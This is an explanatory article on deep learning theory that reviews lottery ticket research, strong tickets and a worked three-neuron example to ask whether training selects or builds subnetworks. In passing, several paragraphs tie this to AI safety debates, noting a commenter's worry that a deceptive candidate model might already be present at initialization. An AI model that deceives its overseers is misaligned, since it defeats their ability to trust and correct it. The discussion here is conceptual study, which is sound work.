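# Does neural network training select among pre-existing subnetworks or build new ones?

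## What is the difference between selecting a subnetwork and building one?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The weights start out random, and the network is useless until training on examples enables it to do things like read handwriting or write a computer program. Researchers disagree about how to describe what training does. Some describe it as selection, in which the random starting weights already make available an enormous number of partial networks, or of possible functions, and training settles on one that fits the data. Others describe it as construction, in which training makes internal parts that did not exist before. The disagreement belongs to deep learning theory, but people who work on AI safety have also taken it up because some arguments about the goals a trained system is likely to have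 start from one of these two descriptions.

### Weights, gradients and features

A neural network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common function, the rectifier, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The layers between the raw input and the output layer are called hidden layers.

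Initialization means the random values that the weights hold before any training. To improve on them, training needs a score, and the loss supplies it: a single number that measures how far the network's answers fall from the right ones. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone rose a little. Training moves every weight against its slope:

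new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, repeats this many times on small random batches of the data. It uses only the slope of the loss, so if a tiny change to a weight makes no difference to the loss, SGD leaves that weight where it is, even when a large change would help a great deal.

A feature is a property of the input, such as an edge at a certain angle or the presence of a dog, that a neuron or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) in the network responds to. A subnetwork is what remains of a network after setting some of its weights to zero, and the mask is the list of weights to keep. Each weight is either kept or set to zero, so a network with N weights has 2^N subnetworks, which is more than a million for just twenty weights.

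### Three accounts of training

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large random network contains a much smaller subnetwork, or "winning ticket", that matches the full network's accuracy in a similar number of steps when trained alone from its original initial weights. They also conjectured, but did not test, that SGD in the full network "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". Popular retellings go further. According to LessWrong's summary page, *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the subnetwork already approximates the finished network before training, and training mostly increases its contribution.

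The Bayesian sampling account concerns whole functions. If we draw the weights at random many times, some functions appear far more often than others. Those frequencies form a prior over functions, and removing every function that fails to fit the training data leaves a Bayesian posterior. The forum commenter interstice, who is sceptical of the account, divides it in *All of interstice's Comments + Replies* into the claim that the map from weights to functions favours simple functions and the claim that SGD amounts to random selection.

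On the feature-learning account, training substantially changes the hidden layers to suit the task, and this change produces the finished network's features. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shape a network, describes modern models as large, "initially unorganised" systems that acquire structure progressively.

### A fixed menu, or a model made step by step

The most useful statement of the difference between these accounts comes from a comment on *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review by the independent researcher Alex Flint. In the review, Flint admitted being puzzled by John Wentworth's revised hypothesis, in which the "tickets" are functions in the network's tangent space (roughly, those reachable by a linear approximation around the initial weights) rather than subnetworks. The commenter replied that one can imagine a whole family of lottery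 ticket hypotheses in which initialization fixes a space of candidate models, and SGD then raises the weight of some and lowers the weight of others, "as opposed to constructing a model incrementally".

The same comment gives an example of each extreme. Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that no real computer could fully carry out, starts with every possible program. As data arrive, the programs that predict them perfectly gain weight and the rest lose it, but no new programs are added. Biological evolution is the other extreme, in which a long time passed before anything much like an agent existed.

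Evolution is an example of construction, even though its mechanism is called natural selection. Selection in each generation acts only on the variants alive at that moment, and the variants of the thousandth generation did not exist in the first. They arose by mutation from the survivors of earlier selection. So evolution selects at every step and constructs over the long run, and the same description could apply to SGD. The distinction mattered to the commenter for a practical reason: if every candidate is present from the beginning, a deceptive one may be too.

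The definition would count every training method as selection, including evolution, if the candidates were all the functions a network could compute under some setting of its weights. The architecture alone fixes that set, before the weights are initialized, so the word "selection" would no longer distinguish anything. A commenter on another of Flint's posts, *parsing abram on gradations of inner alignment obstacles*, made this point by noting that a rock, viewed as a giant mixture of computations, also "contains" deceptive agents. For a selection view to have content, the candidates have to be present in the random network in some stronger sense that affects what SGD does next.

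Claims of selection also differ in what they treat as the candidates. For Frankle and Carbin, the candidates are subnetworks. On the Bayesian account they are whole functions, or complete mappings from inputs to outputs, and many different weight settings can give the same function. A candidate could also be something much smaller, such as a single neuron or direction that already responds to a useful property. Training can select among candidates of one kind without selecting among those of another. A network might keep all its original neurons and combine them into a function that none of them computes, in which case training selects features but builds a function. Or training might remake every neuron while the odds of ending at a given function still match the odds under random draws of the weights. The Bayesian account requires only that these odds match. It could therefore be right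 about which functions training reaches even if the feature-learning account is right about how training reaches them, and much of the apparent disagreement between the two may come from people talking about different objects.

### Four tests

Given a particular candidate, four questions help to decide whether training selected it or built it.

1. Does the candidate work before training?
2. Can SGD detect it in the intact network, or does it appear only after someone deletes other weights?
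3. Does initialization predict which candidate wins?
4. Does the candidate itself change during training?

Wentworth's post, *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, and the long argument beneath it concern the first two. The simplest example of a candidate that works before training would be a neuron in the random network that already responds to dogs. Wentworth finds this implausible for dogs but fairly plausible for something as simple as an edge. A winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense does not have to work before training. Flint stresses that the ticket is untrained but has some property that makes it easy to train.

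Deletion matters because a subnetwork inside a full network does not run on its own. Flint notes that each neuron's output combines the outputs of all the subnetworks that include it, usually exponentially many. A subnetwork that would recognize dogs in isolation may contain no neuron that correlates with dogs while the rest of the network is attached. Wentworth concludes that nothing would lead SGD to strengthen it. In his extreme example, many parallel connections join every pair of neurons, with weights that double from one connection to the next, so keeping the right subset can give any total strength. Masks can then turn this network into any circuit with the same number of neurons. He says it seems wrong to claim that the original network contained anything useful.

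His critics in the thread conceded part of this. One asked why a single neuron should be the standard, when gradient descent could just as easily pick up a linear combination of neurons. Wentworth agreed that the right standard is probably between one neuron and free pruning. Another suggested that the slope on a connection roughly measures how much it contributes to good subcircuits compared with bad ones, so SGD might get some signal even when subcircuits are tangled together. Both replies are fair, so the second test is based on slopes and doesn't specify what form the candidate takes.

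To test whether initialization predicts which subnetwork wins, an experimenter can keep the mask and draw new random weights, or keep the weights and scramble the mask. Frankle's MIT thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, makes both comparisons. The fourth test is how much training changes the subnetwork. Flint thinks that even where a random network contains a subnetwork that is better than chance, training changes it very significantly rather than just amplifying it.

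### A network with three hidden neurons

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how the answers can differ. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three hidden neurons with rectifiers. At the start their weights on (x₁, x₂) are:

- neuron A: (1, 0)
- neuron B: (−2, 1)
- neuron C: (−2, −1)

The network multiplies each neuron's output by an output weight and adds up the results. The three output weights all start at 1 and bring the total number of weights to nine. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on three training examples. Every step uses all three, so batch sampling adds no randomness.

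Suppose only the output weights can change. The training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the correct outputs are 0, 1 and 0. Each input activates exactly one neuron (A, B and C respectively) at a strength of 1, so the untrained network outputs 1 every time. The loss initially has a slope of 1 for the output weights of A and C, and a slope of 0 for B's. With a step size of one half, the output weights of A and C fall from 1 to ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, while B's stays at 1. Training eventually leaves only neuron B, with its initial weights unchanged.

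Training can instead start from the same network, hold the output weights at 1 and change the input weights. The training inputs are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the right answers are 1, 2 and 0, which is x₁ + x₂. Neurons B and C output zero on all three inputs, so their slopes are zero and their weights never change. Neuron A outputs 1 on all three because it ignores x₂. Changing only the output weights could not fix this, since the network would still give the same answer to every input. But the loss has an initial slope of −2 for A's weight on x₂. With a step size of one quarter, that weight climbs from 0 to ½, ¾, ⅞ and on towards 1, and A's direction turns from 0° to 27°, 37°, 41° and on towards 45°. Neuron A ends up computing x₁ + x₂, which no neuron computed before.

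| Test | Only the output weights change | The input weights rotate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the candidate work before training? | Yes: B already outputs 0, 1, 0 | No: A outputs 1, 1, 1 where the task needs 1, 2, 0 |
| Can SGD detect it without deletions? | Yes: the slopes push A and C down and spare B | There is no finished feature to detect, and none of the 512 masks yields one; there is only a slope that leads towards it |
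| Does initialization predict the winner? | Yes: B's input weights fit the task from the start | In part: it settles which neuron will turn, but not which way |
| Does the candidate change? | No, only its share of the output | Yes, by 45° |

The third row needs careful reading. If the right answers in the rotating case are changed to 1, 0 and 2, neuron A starts from the same initial weights but turns 45° the other way and computes x₁ − x₂. Initialization determined where the new feature would form, while the data determined what it would be. A strong link between initial weights and final outcome is therefore not enough to show selection.

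The case with fixed neurons also isn't always pure selection. If its right answers were 3, 1 and −2, the output weights would move to those values. The three neurons would not change, but no neuron or subnetwork of the untrained network computes the resulting function.

The same nine weights can also illustrate Wentworth's worry about deletion. Suppose the inputs are again (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the right answers are now 0, 1 and 0. If we delete B's weight of −2 on x₁ and A's output weight, the untrained network gets every example right. It therefore contains a strong ticket, or supermask, which is a subnetwork that performs the task with its random weights unchanged. In the intact network, however, the −2 outweighs everything else that reaches B, so the neuron outputs zero on all three examples. Every slope on its weights is then zero, and SGD never changes them.

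## What do lottery ticket experiments show about training?

The network with three hidden neurons contained a mask that would have made it work, but SGD could not reach it. Frankle and Carbin, by contrast, found their winning tickets by training the full network first and deriving the mask from the result, so a winning ticket has at least some connection to what SGD did. Researchers still disagree about how much that connection proves.

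### Train, remove, rewind, repeat

Later papers call the procedure iterative magnitude pruning. It goes as follows:

1. Initialize a network at random and save a copy of the weights.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a share of the remaining weights, usually 20%, starting with those closest to zero.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved initial values.
5. Train the smaller network, then go back to step 3.

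If each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 21% are left after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. Pruning in a single round also produces winning tickets, but they need more weights to reach the same accuracy.

Frankle and Carbin first tested Lenet, a network of 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. With 21% of its weights left, the ticket reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. Its accuracy peaked at 0.3 percentage points above the full network's with 13.5% of the weights left, and fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%. They then tested three convolutional networks of 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, which scan an image with small shared filters, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. These tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were, at best, more than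 three percentage points more accurate. They remained more accurate until only about 2% of the weights were left.

The control experiment kept each mask but drew new random weights. On Lenet, the subnetworks with new weights fell below the full network's accuracy when 21% of the weights remained, whereas the tickets with their original initial weights did not fall below it until 2.9% remained. A ticket's structure alone therefore can't explain its success. But two of the convolutional networks kept or even improved their accuracy with new weights after moderate pruning. On VGG-19, a network of 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin confirmed another group's finding that new weights do just as well until about 80% of the weights are gone, so the initial values matter there only under heavier pruning.

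Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights move further during training than the other weights do, so the ticket is a good starting point for training even though its weights don't begin close to their final values. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, narrowed down what makes the initial values work by showing that new values also train well if they keep the signs of the old ones. They also found that applying some masks to an untrained network raises its accuracy far above chance, which makes the resulting subnetworks examples of strong tickets.

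### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The experiments support the lottery ticket hypothesis, which claims only that such subnetworks exist. Frankle and Carbin also made an untested conjecture that SGD finds and trains one of these subnetworks inside the intact network. They used it to explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones: a larger network has more subnetworks, and so more chances that one has good initial weights.

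Someone could accept the hypothesis and reject the conjecture without contradiction. The pruning procedure uses only the size of each weight at the end of the full network's training, and doesn't track what SGD did to any subnetwork along the way. The selection account of training depends on the conjecture, because the hypothesis is only about networks that have already had most of their weights removed.

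### Larger networks need some training first

Tests on larger networks cast doubt on the hypothesis. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure on standard image networks, including two trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With standard training settings, they found winning tickets only in Lenet. In the other networks, the pruned subnetwork fell 2.4 to 3.2 points short of the full network, and it did about as well with fresh weights.

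They fixed this by rewinding the surviving weights to their values after k steps of ordinary training, rather than to their initial values. When k was a few percent of the full training run, the subnetworks matched the full network again. Because these subnetworks no longer start from random weights, Frankle and colleagues called them "matching" subnetworks instead of winning tickets.

To find out why the later starting point helps, they measured how much the outcome of training depends on the random order of the data. They made two copies of a network at step k and trained both to the end, each with its own data order and its own random alterations of the images. Then they took the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, and measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them:

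weights at α = (1 − α) × W₁ + α × W₂, for α from 0 to 1

instability = highest error on the line − average error of the two ends

A network is stable at step k if the instability is under two percentage points, and the two end points are then called linearly mode connected. From that step on, training ends in the same low-error region whatever the order of the data. Only LeNet was stable at step 0. For all the other standard networks, the error on the line between the end points rose to the level of random guessing.

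| Network and data | Full network's accuracy | Pruned, rewound to step 0 | Same mask, fresh weights | Pruned network stable from | Full network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | step 500 (0.8% of training) | step 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
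| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | epoch 5 (5.5%) | epoch 18 (20%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | epoch 6 (3.5%) | epoch 28 (16%) |

The pruned networks became stable and began to match the full networks at almost exactly the same rewinding step. Except in Lenet, subnetworks with random masks or fresh weights never became stable at these sizes, however late the rewinding step.

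This counts against the selection account. If a matching subnetwork of ResNet-20 exists only from step 500, it was not among the candidates in the randomly initialized network. Five hundred steps cover 64,000 images, more than a full pass through CIFAR-10's training set. ResNet-50 needs five passes through ImageNet before it contains one. A defender of selection can still argue that training selects among candidates produced in its early phase, but that description also fits evolution.

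The instability at step 0 also counts against the idea that initialization determines which candidate wins, because the same initial weights led to different regions depending on the data order. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because high error on the line between two networks' weights does not prove that they learned different things. If two networks have identical hidden neurons in a different order, they compute exactly the same function. Yet halfway between them, every neuron is an average of two unrelated ones, and the error may be very high.

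The failure of one search method also does not prove that there are no winning tickets to find. The position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) treats the research so far as a strong indication that the hypothesis holds broadly, even though finding tickets before training is impractical. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (Paul, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) is more cautious, saying that matching subnetworks "are not known to exist in general at random initialization". The more cautious statement fits the results better for networks of ordinary size trained with ordinary settings.

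The same paper investigated what the network gains in those first steps. On CIFAR-10, 400 steps of ordinary training were enough to prepare the network for pruning, and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, 800 were. On CIFAR-100, a random 4.1% of the training images worked at least as well as the whole set over the same number of steps. Training on only the easiest images halved the necessary steps, while training on the hardest ones did harm. When the researchers scrambled a tenth of the labels, small random subsets stopped working but the easiest images still did. The early phase probably builds something coarse, because so few easy examples can hardly contain the details of the finished function. Training has to construct something before a matching subnetwork exists, but perhaps not very much, which restores some support for the selection account.

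### Tickets depend on the learning rate

Frankle and Carbin had already noticed that their results depended on the learning rate, the step size in SGD. At the standard rate of 0.1, the subnetworks found by pruning VGG-19 and ResNet-20 did no better with their original weights than with newly initialized ones. The original weights again had an advantage at 0.01, and also with warmup, in which the learning rate climbs gradually from zero, over the first 10,000 steps for VGG-19 and the first 20,000 for ResNet-20. With warmup, VGG-19 had winning tickets as small as 1.5% of its weights, but on ResNet-20 warmup worked only when the peak rate was below 0.1.

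A low learning rate also makes the full network worse, so it is easier for a ticket to match. Ma, Yuan and colleagues measured this in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021), using ResNet-20 with about 91% of the weights removed. With a learning rate of 0.005 and 78 epochs, roughly the original number, the full network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1% and the mask with fresh weights 80.3%, so the ticket appeared to be a winning ticket. After 160 epochs, the full network reached 89.6% and the ticket 87.4%, so the ticket no longer matched it. The same full network reached 92.3% when trained at a rate of 0.1.

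Ma and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. On CIFAR-10, a ticket's accuracy must come within half a percentage point of the full network's at its best settings. The ticket must also clearly beat both the same mask with new random weights and a small ordinary network with the same number of weights. They tested several ResNets, VGG-16 and MobileNet on four datasets and found no clear case, though MobileNet came close. In VGG-16 the ticket matched the full network, but so did the same mask with new random weights, so the original initial values gave no advantage. Under a looser standard, where the ticket only has to match a full network trained at a less favourable learning rate, most of the networks had tickets on the small datasets.

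The results of Frankle and colleagues suggest why the learning rate matters. The lower rates and the warmup that brought winning tickets back in ResNet-20 and VGG-16 also made the pruned networks stable from step 0. So tickets at initialization seem to appear where the initial weights strongly influence the outcome, and large early steps weaken that influence. In ResNet-20, the conditions that favour tickets reduced the full network's accuracy from 91.7% to 88.8% at the low rate and 89.7% with warmup. In VGG-16, warmup barely reduced accuracy (93.4% against 93.7%), so dismissing winning tickets as a product of bad training would be too strong.

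### What information is in the mask?

The procedure takes the mask from the end of training and applies it to weights from the beginning, so the mask carries information backwards. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) identifies what kind of information this is.

Each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one axis per weight. Fixing some weights at zero confines training to a flat slice of that space. Paul and colleagues found that when a round of pruning succeeded, error stayed low along the straight line between the old solution and the new, smaller one. When pruning had gone too far and the subnetwork no longer matched the full network's accuracy, error rose along the line. They concluded that a good mask identifies a slice that passes through the low-error region where the larger network ended up. SGD then returns to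 that region from the rewound weights, because by the rewinding point it can recover from a disturbance as large as the pruning. A random mask, or one that removes the smallest weights at the rewinding point, leads to higher error, so the useful information in a good mask comes from later training.

Their account also explains why pruning must be gradual. Removing weights moves the network away from its solution, and the flatter the error is nearby, the farther the network can safely move. Each round of retraining then produces a new set of small weights to remove.

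Lottery tickets relearn the solution their mask came from, as we would expect if the mask leads training back to it. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) found that tickets are not generally easier to train than other sparse networks, and that their gradients are about as weak. They succeed because they start close enough to the pruned network they came from for training to lead back to it, and they end up computing nearly the same function.

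Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. On CIFAR-10, repeated runs of one ticket disagreed on 3.5% of test images, while networks that were trained and pruned separately disagreed on 9.3%.

Their main experiment tried to move a mask to a different initialization. The neurons within a hidden layer are interchangeable: swapping two of them, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So network A might detect vertical edges with its fifth neuron and network B with its twelfth. A mask from A keeps the connections that the fifth neuron needs, which is no help to B. Adnan and colleagues trained both networks in full and paired up the neurons whose activity was most alike on the training images. They then reordered A's mask to fit B and trained B under it from an early rewinding point. With 90% of the weights removed,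 the accuracies were:

| | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 at four times the width, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 92.8% | 78.4% |
| A's mask on A's weights | 91.2% | 75.4% |
| A's mask reordered for B | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| A's mask on B, not reordered | 88.7% | 71.1% |

Reordering recovered between a quarter and a third of the performance the mask lost in the move. It worked better in wider networks, where neurons are easier to pair up. Neither the reordered mask nor the original ticket worked well from step 0.

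The result changes how to interpret the fresh-weights control. Drawing new weights under an old mask replaces the supposedly lucky values, but it also breaks the correspondence between the mask and the neurons. This mismatch probably caused some of the accuracy loss in Frankle and Carbin's control. The mask seems to combine a pattern of connections that suits the task with an arrangement of neurons that suits one particular initialization. Similarly, for the rotating neuron, initialization determined which neuron would turn and the data determined what it would become. Adnan and colleagues had to train B completely before they could pair its neurons with A's, so their method doesn't show that the arrangement can be read from B's random weights.

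### Tests in language models

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain matching subnetworks, but *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) notes that researchers found them by rewinding the weights to a point after some training.

Recent work on language models starts much later in training. In *BnBERT-iPET* (2026), which prunes a Bengali language model, the "initial" weights of a winning ticket come from a model already pretrained on a large body of text. In *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters*, Damirchi, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues studied adapters, the small sets of extra weights that people often train instead of a whole pretrained model. They found sparse subnetworks within adapters that match the full adapter.

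In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. In each run, they let only a random 1% of the weights change. They tried 20 such subsets, any two of which shared almost no weights, and nearly all of them did as well as training every weight, or better. Performance held up down to about 0.05% of the weights but dropped sharply at 0.01%. The small subsets needed much higher learning rates, and their training collapsed more often.

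These subsets are not tickets in Frankle and Carbin's sense, since the other 99% of the weights keep their pretrained values and remain in use. Adewuyi and colleagues explain the result by arguing that this kind of training only has to move the model in a few directions, and that almost any large enough group of weights can produce such a movement. They estimate about 44 directions for the smaller model on a sorting task. All of these language model tests start from a pretrained model, so they can't settle what training does to a randomly initialized one.

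### Did the full network use the ticket?

A subnetwork that trains well alone need not be the part that the full network relied on, because SGD may update it quite differently when the other weights are present. Trainable subnetworks are also common. Frankle and colleagues found that random masks match the full network as long as they keep more than about 80% of the weights in ResNet-20, or 17% in VGG-16. It is implausible that the full network used each of those random subnetworks and ignored the rest. The Qwen experiments, which involved 20 subsets that hardly overlap, are a stronger example, and there is no reason to think any of those subsets is special.

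The best reply is that a winning ticket's mask isn't arbitrary. It keeps the weights that became large when the full network was trained, it works at sizes where random masks fail, and the retrained ticket reaches nearly the same solution as the full network. Paul and colleagues had raised some doubt about this last point by finding that an error barrier can separate the full network from its smallest matching subnetwork. Adnan and colleagues traced the barrier to a side effect of averaging the two networks, which makes neuron activity unnaturally weak. Once they rescaled the activity, blends of the ticket and the full network had low error.

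Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained networks of 16 or 32 hidden neurons to evaluate logical formulas. The useful features in this task correspond to known patterns of positive and negative signs, so the researchers could list which neuron carried which feature. A ticket with half of the first layer's weights rebuilt 53% of the full network's features on the same neurons, compared with 20% for a random mask of the same size.

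Bebchuk and Shavit also looked at the full network before training. Of the places that would later hold a finished feature, 59% already had at most one wrong sign out of four, compared with 39% of all places. This is about the most direct support there is for the idea that SGD favours parts with a good start, but it comes from a toy problem, and about four in ten of the finished features had no such start. Bebchuk and Shavit warn against describing a ticket as a finished circuit in the initial weights.

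The reply shows that the ticket resembles the trained full network. Some resemblance was expected, because the mask is derived from that trained network, but the conjecture is about how the network got there. To test it, researchers would have to identify the winning weights from the initial state alone and then show that the full network comes to depend on them. Attempts to choose masks before training have not worked well. Evci and colleagues cite later work by Frankle suggesting that such methods benefit from how many weights they keep in each layer rather than which ones. As of late 2025, *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* still described an efficient and fully accurate search near initialization as an open problem. Frankle has also said that he no longer thinks people should research lottery tickets, because there are more interesting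 problems.

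## How much of the finished function is present before training?

Unlike a winning ticket, a strong ticket works with its random weights unchanged, without training. Strong tickets are therefore the best evidence that a random network already contains a solution, but the mask that selects those weights may supply most of the solution.

### How researchers find the mask

Zhou and colleagues came across strong tickets while studying why Frankle and Carbin's procedure sets the removed weights to zero. When they froze those weights at their initial values instead, the subnetworks usually trained worse. They then zeroed only the removed weights that had shrunk during training and left the others at their initial values, which worked at least as well as the original procedure. They explained this as "masking is training", because zeroing a weight that was shrinking moves it in the same direction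 as SGD did.

If part of the finished function is present before training, removing some weights with a mask should improve an untrained network. Frankle and Carbin's kind of mask gave a randomly initialized network nearly 40% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 10% for guessing. A mask that also removed weights whose sign changed during training reached 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10.

Those masks came from trained networks. Zhou and colleagues next froze the random weights and trained the mask directly. They gave each weight a probability of being kept, drew a random mask from those probabilities at each step, and used SGD to adjust them. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. They then made all the weights in a layer the same size, keeping only their random signs, and rescaled them to compensate for the missing connections. With these changes, the best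 masks reached 98.0% and 76.5%, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for ordinary training of the same networks.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the random draws with a method called edge-popup:

1. Freeze the random weights and give each one a score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring share of each layer, such as 30%, and run that subnetwork on a batch of data.
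3. Update every score, including the scores of weights that are currently switched off.
4. Repeat with the new top scorers.

The update in step 3 is:

new score = old score − (step size × slope at the receiving neuron × output of the sending neuron × frozen weight)

The slope at the receiving neuron is the rate at which the loss would rise if that neuron's input rose. Ordinary SGD multiplies this slope by the sending neuron's output and uses the product to change the weight. Edge-popup also multiplies that product by the frozen weight, and uses the result to change the connection's score. The score rises when the connection's contribution would push the receiving neuron's input in the direction that lowers the loss. So the search for a strong ticket is a form of gradient descent, with as many adjustable numbers as ordinary training has.

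Edge-popup worked on ImageNet too:

| Network | What was trained | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | All weights | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | All weights | 25 million | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, equal-sized weights | Mask only | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | All weights | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ordinary random weights | Mask only | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
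| Wide ResNet-50, equal-sized weights | Mask only | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

The best mask performed as well as a smaller network trained in the ordinary way, but scored about five points lower than the same network with trained weights. It worked best when the random weights differed only in sign, so the weights themselves could contribute very little. The mask, by contrast, is large, because specifying which 30% of 69 million connections to keep takes about 60 million bits.

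Finding strong tickets is still difficult. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, regard their existence as settled and extraction as the remaining problem. Users of edge-popup must choose how many weights to keep in each layer, and its accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on that choice. Double-scoring adds dummy scores to each layer, and these compete with the real scores for a fixed number of places, which determines how many real weights are kept. Its subnetworks reached 82.7% accuracy with 81% of the weights removed, close to the 84.5% of a fully trained network. Edge-popup reached 77.7%, but with 90% of the weights removed, so part of the gap comes from double-scoring keeping more weights. On CIFAR-10, with subnetworks of equal size, both methods reached 46 to 47%. Christopherson and colleagues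 have not tested double-scoring on transformers or large networks.

### Why large random networks contain strong tickets

Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that strong tickets had to exist because the number of subnetworks grows so quickly with width. Even if each subnetwork has only a tiny chance of resembling a given trained network, a wide enough network should contain one that does.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, 2020) proved that, for any target network with bounded weights, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. Their proof builds the target one weight at a time. To imitate a neuron's weight on one input, they look for a path from that input through a random hidden neuron such that the path's two weights multiply to about the right value. They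 then delete the hidden neuron's other inputs. A second path handles negative inputs, which the rectifier would otherwise block. If the neuron has d inputs and the tolerated error is ε, a random path is close enough with a probability of about ε/d, so a layer with many times d/ε hidden neurons almost certainly contains the necessary paths.

Reproducing a target network by pruning a random one requires an enormous random network if each target weight has to be matched by a single random weight. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the size by adding several random weights together to approximate each target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.41 and the random weights available are 0.62, −0.81, 0.17, −0.35 and 0.94. The closest single weight is 0.62, which misses by 0.21. But the sum of all of them except 0.17 is 0.40, which misses by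 only 0.01.

Fifteen random numbers between −1 and 1 are about 0.13 apart on average, so the closest one typically misses a target by several hundredths. But fifteen numbers have 2^15, or 32,768, subsets. The sums of these subsets mostly lie within a few units of zero, and near a typical target neighbouring sums are only one or two ten-thousandths apart. Each extra random number doubles the number of subsets and roughly halves the error. Getting within ε of a target therefore takes a number of random numbers proportional to log(1/ε) when they can be summed, rather than 1/ε when only one can be used. With this method, the random network has to be wider than the target network only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target network's size and the precision required.

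### How much information does the mask hold?

Specifying one of the 32,768 subsets takes 15 bits, one for each number kept or dropped. A weight between −1 and 1, rounded to the nearest ten-thousandth, has about 20,000 possible values, so specifying it takes between 14 and 15 bits. The mask that selects the subset therefore holds about as much information as the weight it replaces.

Pensia and colleagues proved that, in general, this overhead is unavoidable. A random network that can imitate every target of a given kind must have at least as many masks as there are distinguishable targets. For linear functions with d inputs and d outputs, the network needs at least on the order of d² × log(1/ε) weights. The target has d² weights, and log(1/ε) is roughly the number of bits needed to write each one to the required precision.

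They also tried the construction on a network already trained to 97.19% accuracy on MNIST. For each of its 397,000 weights, they drew about 21 random numbers and had a solver find the subset that best approximated the weight. The new network was just as accurate, but the search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The masks recording the chosen subsets contained about 8.3 million bits, compared with 12.7 million for the original weights in 32-bit format. The random numbers were unrelated to handwriting, so everything specific to the task came from the trained weights that the solver was copying.

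In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021), Shen, Yao and colleagues made each layer of a translation model by applying a different mask to the same set of random weights. With pretrained word representations, the model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on a German–English benchmark. Because the layers share the same weights, only their masks can make them do different things.

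This information can also go in a prompt instead of a mask. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a completely random one-layer transformer can perform a standard form of smoothing, which predicts a value by averaging nearby examples, when given the right "soft prompt". A soft prompt is a list of input vectors that its designer can set to any values. Here the designer puts the examples in it.

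Selection always requires some information. Picking one of a thousand candidates, for example, takes about ten bits. If each candidate is a complete program a million bits long, those ten bits are a tiny part of the result, and the rest was already in the candidate. With strong lottery tickets, there are so many candidates that specifying one takes about as many bits as writing out the network. In that case, it is hard to say that the finished function was already present in any useful sense.

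### Does pruning reveal a circuit or create one?

Several commenters on Wentworth's post argued about what it means for a network to contain a circuit. One cited Zhou and colleagues, who got 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a pruned network whose weights were untrained, as evidence that something like a dog recognizer exists at initialization. Wentworth answered that pruning changes what the neurons compute, so SGD has nothing to strengthen in such a subnetwork before it is pruned.

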